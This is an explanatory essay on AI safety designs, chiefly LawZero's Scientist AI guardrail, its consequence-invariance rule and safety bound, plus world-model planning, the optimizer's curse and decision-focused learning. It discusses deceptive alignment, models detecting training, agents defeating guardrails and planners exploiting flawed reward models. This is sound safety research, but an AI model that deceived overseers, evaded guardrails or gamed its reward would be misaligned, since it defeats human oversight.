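Ordinary program code around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, decides whether to release the Predictor's answers, using rules that people can inspect. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the Scaffold checks the probability that the release will cause an event the designers have marked as harmful. That probability is 30%, so the Scaffold withholds the 55% and returns "noprediction".

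The Scaffold also asks how likely the same harm would be if it released nothing. Bengio and colleagues compare the two probabilities on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

Δ = logit(chance of harm if released) − logit(chance of harm if withheld)

Negative values count as zero. The Scaffold withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that people choose. LawZero's example doesn't give the risk of harm if the system stays silent, so the table uses two possible values for it. The table also adds two cases with different risks and sets α at 1.5.

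| Chance of harm if released | Chance of harm if withheld | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 3.75 | Withhold |
| 30% | 29% | 0.05 | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.30 | Withhold |
| 60% | 30% | 1.25 | Release |

In the second row, the user could probably make the toxin anyway, so the answer adds little risk. The last two rows show that the log-odds scale allows only small increases in risk when harm is rare, but much larger ones when harm is already likely. The system withholds an answer that adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk and releases one that adds 30. Designers could choose a lower α, but the system would then withhold more answers. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would not be true if, say, a doctor urgently needed an answer about an antidote.

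This is close to the division of labour in decision analysis. The Predictor supplies probabilities, while people supply the list of harms and the threshold, α. If they lowered α, the Predictor's estimate of the chance of making the toxin would still be 55%.

The separation isn't complete, because the design also requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about the listed harms. Asking more questions about floods doesn't change the correct answer to any of them, unlike counting flood errors twice. But a network with limited training will be more accurate on subjects that made up more of its training. If the designers changed the list of harms and retrained the Predictor, some of its answers would probably change.

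### Consequence invariance

A training process has consequence invariance if the later effects of a prediction never influence which predictor results. Bengio and colleagues apply this to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which version to keep. It forbids developers from:

- rewarding the Predictor for what its answers bring about, including approval from users;
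- rewarding it for the accuracy of its forecasts after release, since it could improve that score by making the world easier to predict;
- using its own forecasts of such effects as a training signal, even if nobody ever sees the answers;
- choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a network that engineers save during training, by their results after deployment;
- adding the results of deployment to the dataset of a training run that is still under way.

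Breaking the rule about checkpoints can create a bias that nobody intended. Suppose engineers lend two checkpoints to two groups of similar towns. One checkpoint correctly assigns a flood a probability of 0.3, and the other assigns it 0.5. A barrier costs 40 and prevents a loss of 100, so only the towns given the 0.5 estimate build one. Those towns suffer no flood damage, so the engineers, who look only at damage, keep the checkpoint that exaggerates the risk. Their selection has the same effect as code that raises the probability when the loss is large.

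A consequence-invariant Predictor can still learn to forecast what would follow from an action, or from one of its own answers, as long as training scores those forecasts only by how well they match the posterior. If an answer could make itself true, as an election forecast might, the Scaffold uses an audited rule to choose among the self-consistent answers.

Developers may also record what happens after deployment and train a later version on those records. Through this slower channel, one version's answers can change the world and so change the next version's training data. Bengio and colleagues reply that no training run rewards a Predictor for influencing future data. That is a good answer for a single run, but a company that repeatedly kept the designs whose answers had pleased its customers would be selecting for consequences again. The rule therefore has to cover the company's choices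 as well as its code.

They also give a formal definition. Let σ be a reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every probability under the prior. For example, σ might swap heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. Let σQ be the Predictor that answers each question as Q would answer it after the swap. If ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that a training step turns one Predictor into another, training is consequence-invariant when, for every such σ:

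ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

If training favoured Predictors whose answers made heads more likely, swapping the labels would reveal this bias, because the equation would require training to favour tails equally. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior passes a corresponding test for Predictors.

The formal test applies only where there are equally likely futures to swap. In one of their examples, published forecasts influence whether a counter moves left or right. An invariant Predictor cannot steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would steer it to −5. It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image. They also say this invariance is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, so in practice auditors would have to examine how the developers trained it.

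### The safety bound

Even if training never rewards a Predictor for steering events, it might produce a dangerous one by accident. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of this.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | The harmful event, which people specify |
| A_safe | The largest increase in the log-odds of H that people will accept from the whole deployment |
| Dangerous Predictor | One that would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, even with the Scaffold withholding answers |
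| νₜ | The probability distribution over Predictors after t training steps |
| Loss band | A group of Predictors with nearly equal values of J |
| R_shell | The largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training |
| C_bad | The most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any loss band |

The theorem states that, at every step of training:

νₜ(dangerous Predictors) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

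Before training, dangerous Predictors make up at most R_shell of each loss band. Training multiplies their share of each band by at most C_bad. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed R_shell × C_bad. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a billion.

Those two numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. If training concentrated entirely on the dangerous Predictors in some band, C_bad would be at least a trillion in this example, and the bound would be useless. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence invariance removes any signal pointing towards harm. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors if they happened to share some property that affects learning, such as the size of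 their gradients. The paper suggests checking whether such properties predict danger among Predictors with similar losses.

### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio illustrates this with the board game Go. If only 1 move in 100 is good enough and a player must make about 100 moves, the chance of winning by playing at random is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives a similar example in which a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, the Predictor would have to approve about 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If each of these errors is made by 1% of the Predictors in a loss band, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

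An appendix makes the argument more general. Under further assumptions, the dangerous share of a loss band after training is at most:

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

K measures how well the properties visible to training pick out dangerous Predictors, and K₀ measures how far the random starting point already favours them. N is the number of different patterns of error that would cause the harm. Predictors in the band can differ in d independent ways, where d is roughly the number of possible queries. Ψ measures how unusual a harmful pattern is among those differences. Because d is astronomically large, Bengio and colleagues expect the last term to outweigh the others.

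The main question is whether the errors are close to independent. A neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so a single mistaken rule, such as "gradual persuasion does no harm", could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of the Predictors in the band had learned that rule, the dangerous share would be at least 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but acknowledge that dΨ can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. They argue that such a rule would conflict with other evidence and with paraphrases of the same question, which would raise the loss. That seems plausible for subjects with plenty of evidence, but less so for a new kind of harm that few people have written about.

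Another difficulty comes from comparing Predictors with equal losses. R_shell also has to be small among the very rare random networks that predict as well as a trained one, and those would be highly competent. This is harder to believe than the claim that a typical randomly initialised network, which can't do much of anything, couldn't carry out a long deception. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need the stronger claim. Researchers could refute it by finding many dangerous Predictors in one loss band, but a failed search would not establish it.

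A weaker result holds even without the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same Scaffold. Every real Predictor will still be some distance from the posterior, and this result does not show that such a Predictor is safe.

Both results hold only if the posterior itself is safe to use, and the threshold on single answers doesn't guarantee that. If each answer added 0.01 to the log-odds of a harm and the effects accumulated, 1,000 answers would add 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000, even though every answer had passed a threshold of 1.5. Bengio and colleagues treat the posterior's safety as a condition that developers must check or assume for each deployment.

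### What the argument leaves out

The paper lists requirements for contextualization but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Someone still has to build software that can tell measurements from claims about measurements across a large part of the internet. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors wouldn't make much difference. But the paper excludes data deliberately selected to make the posterior cause harm, and a capable attacker might try to supply such data.

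The theorem measures danger using the posterior's probabilities instead of the true ones. Suppose the steps in the toxin query also release a gas that no record in the dataset mentions. An ideal reasoner with the same data would consider the answer safe, so it would count as safe under the theorem. For the same reason, the argument doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, although the Scaffold is meant to block some of it.

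Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it actually believes. Bengio and colleagues say they have solved only part of it. Because the Explainer uses ordinary language, people can question the system about any belief that can be put into words, but the network might hold others that can't. Bengio claims this is tolerable because, with enough data and computing power, people can trust the system's high-confidence answers, even though it may fail to report something it has learned. A cautious user would then treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

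LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, goes further and says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This fits the Predictor, since coordinated deception would make its probabilities less accurate, but it fits the whole system less well, because the system gives up some usefulness each time it withholds a correct answer.

### Experiments

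The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say they are building the system and testing each component at increasing scales. LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models. One study in its publication list concerns two disturbances to a model's internal activity: dropout, which engineers use in training, and Gaussian noise, which they sometimes add when a model is in use. The study discusses whether models could use such a difference to detect when they are in training. This is relevant to LawZero's distrust of current methods, but it doesn't test the new method.

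Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and contextualized data, and measure whether deception falls as training proceeds. The second experiment would produce a more capable system but lose the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch.

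He also reported that, in early work, most of the open-weight models his team tried lost benchmark performance after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. If the new training lowers a model's scores, researchers will therefore need a way to tell a real loss of ability from the loss of this artificial advantage.

### Objections and replies

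The 2025 paper described Scientist AI as having no situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own position in the world. Critics answered that a system able to predict the world would form hypotheses about itself, because it is part of the world. They also doubted that there is a sharp line between predictors and agents. For example, a program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once someone plays the moves it grades highest.

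In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, so they don't rely on it being ignorant of itself. They aim to make it safe by training it without any signal that favours some effects over others. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which would make a long-running plan harder to sustain. They accept the point about chess, and say that a system can be an agent even if the Predictor inside it is not.

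A more practical worry is that someone could repeatedly ask the Predictor which action would most likely achieve a goal, and carry out each answer. Suppose the Predictor's estimates of harm are right on average, but each is slightly off. A program that searches a million plans for one that achieves the goal and passes a safety check based on those estimates will tend to find plans whose harm the Predictor has underestimated.

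Bengio agrees that building such an agent would be easy, and plans to build a safe one. He told 80,000 Hours that no imperfect guardrail can withstand an agent trained separately to defeat it. He therefore plans to use a single network as both agent and guardrail, so that developers can stop the agent from exploiting questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. He expects the same kind of mathematics to provide a guarantee, but the 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor, so the safety of these agents still depends on future work.

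Others doubt that a system that never acts can learn enough. Scientists run experiments because correlations often don't show which of two things causes the other. Bengio replies that the Predictor can learn from records of what other people and machines did and what followed. It could also estimate which new experiment would be most informative, and people or a guarded agent could carry it out. This answers the objection in principle, but learning may be slower. The results would have to go into the context of each query until developers trained a new version.

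Dung and Mai compared Scientist AI with six other approaches to AI safety and considered seven ways in which each might fail. They concluded that four of these didn't apply to Scientist AI, including deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals. They thought it was the only approach that didn't depend on how a system generalises from safety training. Their main criticism was that it was likely to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt companies to use something else. They also suggested that agency might emerge almost inevitably in any sufficiently capable system.

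Bengio expects the opposite on capability. The method can use the same network designs and raw data as ordinary models, and he thinks that learning causes instead of imitating text will help it cope with unfamiliar situations. LawZero's comparison of small models should provide some evidence on this, but it can't show what happens at much larger scales. He and his colleagues rely on consequence invariance and the rarity of dangerous Predictors to address the emergence of agency, so that disagreement depends on the size of C_bad and R_shell.

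Finally, the work may arrive too late. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more, while the leading AI companies were spending hundreds of billions. Bengio said a full agent would need as much computing power as the most advanced models, which LawZero can't afford. He wants to start with a less ambitious guardrail that companies could add to their existing agents, and to strengthen the guarantees if there is time. Developers could probably build that guardrail fastest by adapting an existing model, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

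## Planning agents with a separate world model and objective

Bengio and colleagues want to make a predictor safe by giving it no goals. Engineers who build planning agents usually accept that an agent will have a goal, but they keep it separate from the world model so that they can, for example, give a kitchen robot a new task without retraining its model of how drawers work.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) describes the world model in such a design as a neutral resource, free of the agent's biases. But the forecast for the plan the agent chooses can still be biased, because a planner that compares hundreds of predictions tends to pick one that overestimates how well the plan will meet the objective.

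### One planning cycle

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied a simulated robot arm that has to open a drawer. Its controller repeats these steps 150 times in each attempt:

1. Encode the observation. Software turns the latest sensor readings into a list of numbers describing the current state, such as the positions of the hand and the drawer.
2. Propose actions. The controller starts from a plan that imitates ten demonstrations, and adds random noise to produce 256 variations, each 20 movements long.
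3. Roll the model forward. The model predicts the state after each movement, and uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next. (Bakshi and Bose mostly used the simulator itself for this step, so that any failure would come from the scoring.)
4. Score the imagined results. The objective gives each predicted moment a reward and adds up the 20 rewards.
5. Act. The controller averages the plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carries out only the first movement. Then it observes the result and starts again.

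In the standard version of the last step, each plan's weight is proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ sets how strongly the planner favors higher-scoring plans. Suppose two plans score 10 and 9. If λ is 3, the better plan gets 1.4 times the weight of the other. If λ is 0.01, the better plan gets practically all the weight.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Observing after every movement corrects the agent's estimate of the current state, but the agent still relies on the model to predict what happens next. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) measures how much the correction helps. A planner that saw only the first observation and simulated five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes, and observing after every step raised this to 30%. Simulating thirty steps ahead without further observations raised the success rate from 23% to 36%, but the rollouts took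 six times as much computation.

### What passes between the parts

In principle, the objective enters the cycle only at step 4. Designs differ in whether it can also influence what the model predicts.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an influential version of this design in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a world model that simulates the relevant part of the world and a separate cost module that outputs one number for the agent's predicted discomfort. The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost covers immediate harms, such as damage to the robot, and is hard-wired so that training cannot change it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

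The critic's output depends on both beliefs and goals. If it rates reaching over a hot stove at 30, that number combines the chance of a burn with how bad a burn would be, just as the flood town's expected loss of 30 combined a probability with a loss. An engineer who changed the intrinsic cost could still use the world model, but the critic would be out of date.

In a LessWrong discussion titled *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a contributor objected that LeCun's design leaves open how to specify the cost module, and that many simple choices, such as making human pain a cost, could lead to catastrophe. For example, an agent might minimise pain by sedating everyone. Separating the goal makes it easier to find and replace, but doesn't ensure that it is a good one.

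Later systems use similar world models. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model that learned from web and robot videos and can guide a robot in handling objects without training on the particular task. It predicts compact internal codes instead of pixels. The planner in *The Planning Limits* scores each predicted future by comparing it with a target, so an engineer can change the goal by changing the target. A weakness of this method, according to the paper, is that a short predicted future may be a poor measure of progress towards a distant target. For instance, a robot that has to walk around a table may first need to move away from its target.

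Dreamer agents practise inside the world model during training instead of searching before each action. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without letting it play the real game. In hour-long test games it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to get diamonds after learning only from recordings.

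Its training has three phases. A large network first learns, without rewards, to predict video from earlier frames and the players' actions. Engineers then add inputs that specify a task and outputs that predict actions and rewards. Finally, they freeze the shared network and use imagined games to train only the small parts that choose actions and estimate future reward.

Hafner and colleagues designed their network so that the task does not influence its predictions. The parts that handle the task receive information from the rest of the network but send none back. The predicted effect of swinging a pickaxe is therefore the same whether the task is to mine a diamond or build a wall.

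Half of the recordings in the later phases show players accomplishing one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues left these out when training the video predictions, "to avoid optimistic generations". Suppose that digging in a certain kind of place uncovers a diamond 10% of the time. If half the recordings came from successful attempts, a diamond would appear in 55% of the mixture (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), and the choice of data alone would teach the network to predict success far too often.

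Rewards still shape the model's internal representation. The second phase trains the video-prediction network on errors in predicting rewards and actions as well as errors in predicting the video. Switching between tasks cannot directly change the finished model's predictions, but training it for a different set of tasks probably would. In other designs, the objective shapes the model much more. For example, MuZero, which learned chess and Go, models only what its planner uses.

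### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a framework with three separate parts for proving that an AI system's actions are safe. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification. For example, a town might specify that the chance of floodwater reaching its hospital must stay below 1 in 10,000. An AI could propose any schedule for opening the river gates, but the verifier would accept only one that provably met this limit in the model of the river. The town could then use the schedule without trusting the AI's own goals, as long as it trusted the model of the river.

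The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one part of the programme was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for building such systems. ARIA dropped the planned second phase of that work in November 2025 because the most advanced AI models were improving faster than it had expected (ARIA, 2025).

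ARIA put more effort into mathematical tools instead. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents would produce formally verified software and other products. It also moved the programme's applied work from physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees towards cybersecurity. This probably makes proofs easier to obtain, since engineers can describe a computer program exactly but can only approximate a physical system such as a river.

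Someone also has to write the world models, and doing this by hand for every new situation would be impractical. Djaffal and colleagues asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Of the 135 results, 134 ran correctly, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own reference versions. The most common fault was extra structure. In an auction game, for example, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the description ruled out. Even a correct planner will plan for the wrong game if its model contains such an error.

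This test may understate what current models can do, because the researchers turned reasoning off and newer models have since been released. Some mismatches may also have been reasonable alternatives, since the same game can be described at different levels of detail. Still, a description that runs but doesn't match the intended situation is a problem for anyone who relies on a proof, because the proof can be valid for the wrong situation.

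Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, adds that a model used as a safety check must cover people as well as physics, because many harmful effects of AI are social. A model of the river could show whether a gate schedule protects the hospital, but not whether a false flood warning would start a panic.

| Design | What the world model passes on | What judges it | How goals can still reach the model |
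|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's proposal | Predicted states | A fixed cost and a trained critic | Through the experience the agent collects |
| Dreamer 4 | Imagined video, in coded form | Learned predictors of reward | Through reward training in the second phase |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A formal account of consequences | A written specification and a verifier | Through people's choice of what to model |

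### The optimizer's curse

A world model's forecasts can be misleading once a planner chooses among them, even if no goal has influenced the model. Decision analysts noticed this problem in their own work, and James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose a town is considering three sites for a flood barrier, and each would in truth be worth exactly 0 after costs. An analyst estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (say, $1 million). No estimate is biased. But the town will choose the site with the highest estimate, and the average of the highest of three such draws is:

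3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85

The lowest estimate averages −0.85 and the middle one 0, so the three errors still cancel out on average. But the town builds only at the site that looked best, so it expects to gain about $850,000 and gains nothing.

The curse is weaker when one option really is better than the others, because the winner then owes less to luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three options with equally spaced true values:

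| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of an error in the simulation, their original paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1. The curse therefore fades more slowly than they first reported.

The overestimate also grows with the number of options. If all the options are truly worth 0, the best of 10 looks worth about 1.5, the best of 256 about 2.8, and the best of a million about 4.9. A faster computer lets a planner compare more plans, which can make the forecast for the chosen plan less accurate even if the model stays the same.

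The direction of the error depends on the objective. Suppose an unbiased model predicts the height of a river under several schedules for releasing water from a dam. A town that wants the river low picks the schedule with the lowest prediction, and on average the river is higher than predicted. A rafting company that wants the river high picks the schedule with the highest prediction, and the river tends to be lower than predicted. The model's predictions don't depend on either goal, but each user's goal determines which prediction it acts on.

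### When the errors are systematic

A learned model often makes the same mistake every time it simulates a particular action. These consistent errors are harder to deal with than random ones because a planner can find them and repeatedly choose plans that depend on them. Researchers call this model exploitation.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one way of behaving above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that, if an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, every model that ranks any behaviour above another is exploitable unless its ranking exactly matches the true one. This holds even when the agent considers only behaviour that is close to the best possible. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will find such a reversal, or that the reversal will be large enough to matter.

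The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan without a large reversal. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the results of any action, and ε the largest reversal that people will tolerate. The safe horizon, in effective steps, is:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If ε is 1 and the probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point (δ = 0.01), the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to 101 steps, which is only about nine times as long.

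*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) tests a learned world model, of the kind used in earlier Dreamer agents, in a driving simulator. When the model's internal state was based on real observations, it contained a fairly clear signal of obstacles, but the signal weakened by 57% over 15 imagined steps. Part of that drop may come from the measurement, because the researchers trained their obstacle detector only on states based on real observations. Without privileged information, the planner avoided no obstacles. When obstacles disappear from the imagined road, the planner rates driving straight ahead as safer than it is.

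*Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examines three families of models on 26 Atari games and finds that errors in the predicted score concentrate at moments when the player earns a reward or the game ends. A model can therefore draw almost every frame correctly and still mislead a planner, because the objective depends heavily on a few frames.

Some planners predict their returns much more accurately. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing upright, and finds only small differences over 30 test episodes. The paper suggests that the planner's short horizon and constant replanning explain this. That fits the theory of the safe horizon, though a pendulum is much simpler to model than traffic.

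An error in the objective can do as much damage as one in the world model. Bakshi and Bose's arm opened the drawer in every run when it imitated the demonstrations. They also trained a reward model on 300 pairs of video clips, for which a person had picked the better clip or said "can't tell". The person's choices matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. When the planner searched hard for plans that this reward model scored highly, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The true return fell from 898 to 216.

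The problem came from the 55 pairs the person could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the pairs the person had decided, also in their true order, hard search never opened it. A planner compares many slightly different plans, so it depends on the close comparisons a person finds hardest.

In another test on the drawer task, the researchers replaced the simulator with a world model learned from data. With the true reward, planning still beat imitation, by 1,013 to 898. With a learned reward, searching harder lowered the return from 842 to 650. On this task at least, errors in the reward reduced the return more than errors in the world model did. The researchers could tell because the two parts were separate.

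### Remedies and their costs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. Suppose the town's experience suggests that barrier sites are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate has an error of standard deviation σ, the corrected value is:

corrected value = estimate × 1 / (1 + σ²)

A site with an estimated value of 3 and an error of 2 drops to 0.6, while one with an estimated value of 2 and an error of 0.5 drops to 1.6, so the town should prefer the second site. If the prior is right, the corrected value of the winning site is accurate on average, however many sites the town compared. But shrinking undervalues options that really are exceptional. If the first site is truly worth 3 and the town's experience comes from a different kind of river, shrinking will make the town reject the best site.

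Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty by training several models and subtracting a penalty wherever they disagree. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five reward models understated the spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because all five had learned from the same labels. A penalty can also steer an agent away from actions that are merely unfamiliar, so it never collects the experience that would correct the model.

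Engineers can apply the penalty to the planner's scores without changing the world model's probabilities. If they build the pessimism into the world model instead, it will exaggerate dangers for every other user, like the flood program that raised its probability whenever the loss was large.

A check by a second model removes the curse completely in the simplest case. If a new analyst with independent errors re-estimates the winning barrier site, the new estimate averages 0, the true value. But if the two analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the new estimate still averages 0.68 (0.8 × 0.85). The second model therefore needs its own data as well as extra computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that systems with shared data and representations can fail together. Liu and colleagues point out that a confident but mistaken checker can make an unsafe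 action look certified. The benefit also shrinks if the planner keeps searching until some plan passes the check, as with the Scientist AI guardrail.

*Second Thoughts* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation and uses only one world model. The check runs a new simulation of the planner's proposal and compares it with repeated simulations of what the agent would have done anyway. This should expose a plan that the planner chose because of a lucky simulation, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

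Bakshi and Bose's safest method adjusts how hard the planner searches. Before the robot starts work, someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the reward model agrees with a fraction c of these rankings, its estimated correlation with the truth is sin(π(c − ½)). Agreement on 75% gives 0.71, which allows a moderate search, while 50% gives 0 and the planner stops searching.

| Controller | Return with 500 computer-generated labels | Return with 300 human labels |
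|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no planning | 898 (opened 10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search, learned reward | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| Hard search, penalty for disagreement | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) |
| Search adjusted by 100 rankings | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) |

The adjusted planner opened the drawer every time, but did slightly worse than imitation without planning. On a window-opening task, where search with a learned reward does help, its caution lost some of the gain. Those rankings also came from the true reward, which a robot at work would not have. A person can supply the rankings instead, but can't correct errors they share with the reward model. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model supplied the 100 rankings, the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, compared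 with all 10 when the other researcher supplied them.

Collecting labels where the planner goes helped most. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planner's own attempts, the return from hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised it to 975, which is better than imitation. Similarly, Chu and colleagues describe how world models that learn from an agent's experience become more accurate in the situations that matter for its decisions. But a model trained this way loses some of its independence, as it does when engineers retrain a world model on its planner's failures.

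## The case for fitting the world model to the goal

Many engineers deliberately sacrifice some of a world model's independence by letting the agent's goal shape it. Any model has limited data and capacity, so it will make errors, and they would rather it made them where no decision depends on them. Chu and colleagues similarly define a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it makes possible.

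### Two routes to the station

A driver wants the faster of two routes to the station. The bridge actually takes 10 minutes and the tunnel takes 11. She has two forecasts to choose between.

| | Bridge (minutes) | Tunnel (minutes) | Mean squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True times | 10 | 11 | 0 | Bridge | 0 |
| Forecast one | 10.6 | 10.4 | 0.36 | Tunnel | 1 |
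| Forecast two | 14 | 15 | 16 | Bridge | 0 |

Forecast one is far more accurate by the usual measure, since it is off by only 0.6 minutes per route. But it overestimates one route and underestimates the other, so the slower route looks faster and she chooses it. Forecast two is off by 4 minutes per route, but both errors are the same, so they cancel when she compares the routes.

Suppose her train leaves in 12 minutes, and she will set out only if she expects to catch it. With forecast one, she takes the tunnel and arrives with a minute to spare. With forecast two, she stays at home, although either route would have got her there in time. The 4-minute error was harmless while she only wanted the faster route, so nobody had a reason to correct it.

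### Training on the cost of decisions

Decision-focused learning trains a forecasting model on the cost of the decisions it leads to, instead of on the size of its errors. In an influential version, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, use this measure, which researchers also call regret:

decision loss = true cost of the option chosen using the forecast − true cost of the best option

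The first forecast has a decision loss of 1 and the second has 0. Multiplying a forecast by any positive number doesn't change its loss, so predicting 140 and 150 minutes would score the same as predicting 14 and 15.

Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 observations of the costs of two routes, which depend on a single feature such as the weather. The costs follow curves, but the model is limited to a straight line for each route. Lines fitted by least squares run close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the model selects the wrong route over a wide range of conditions. The lines with the lowest decision loss fit the data very poorly, but they lead to no wrong choices on the 20 observations, because choosing correctly only requires the lines to cross at about the right point.

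Training on this loss is awkward. A small change in the forecast usually leaves the choice as it was, so the loss doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a smoother substitute, SPO+, which is never smaller than the decision loss. With two routes, it reduces to:

SPO+ loss = max(0, true gap − 2 × predicted gap)

The gap is the tunnel's time minus the bridge's. Forecast one predicts a gap of −0.2, so its loss is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The loss falls steadily as the predicted gap grows, and reaches 0 when the predicted gap is half the true gap. Forecast two predicts a gap of 1, so its loss is 0 and training would not correct its 4-minute errors.

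*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) shows more generally which errors this kind of training ignores. Suppose a dispatcher divides a fleet of vans between the two routes. Adding the same number of minutes to both forecasts can't change the best split, because the shares have to add up to 1. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the training signal from the decision loss is the prediction error with such irrelevant parts removed, then rescaled. The removal eliminates all of forecast two's errors of (4, 4) and none of forecast one's errors of (0.6, −0.6).

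### When joint training wins

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the two ways of training need not conflict. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, if the costs vary symmetrically around their average and a few other conditions hold, the forecast that minimises SPO+ is the true average cost. Least squares leads to the same forecast, which also gives the best decisions.

That result covers goals that depend only on an average, such as the lowest average travel time. Liu (2026) explains in *Decision-Focused Learning* that the average isn't enough for many other goals, such as deciding how much stock to order when running out costs more than having some left over. The driver's deadline is another example, since two routes with the same average time can have different chances of taking more than 12 minutes.

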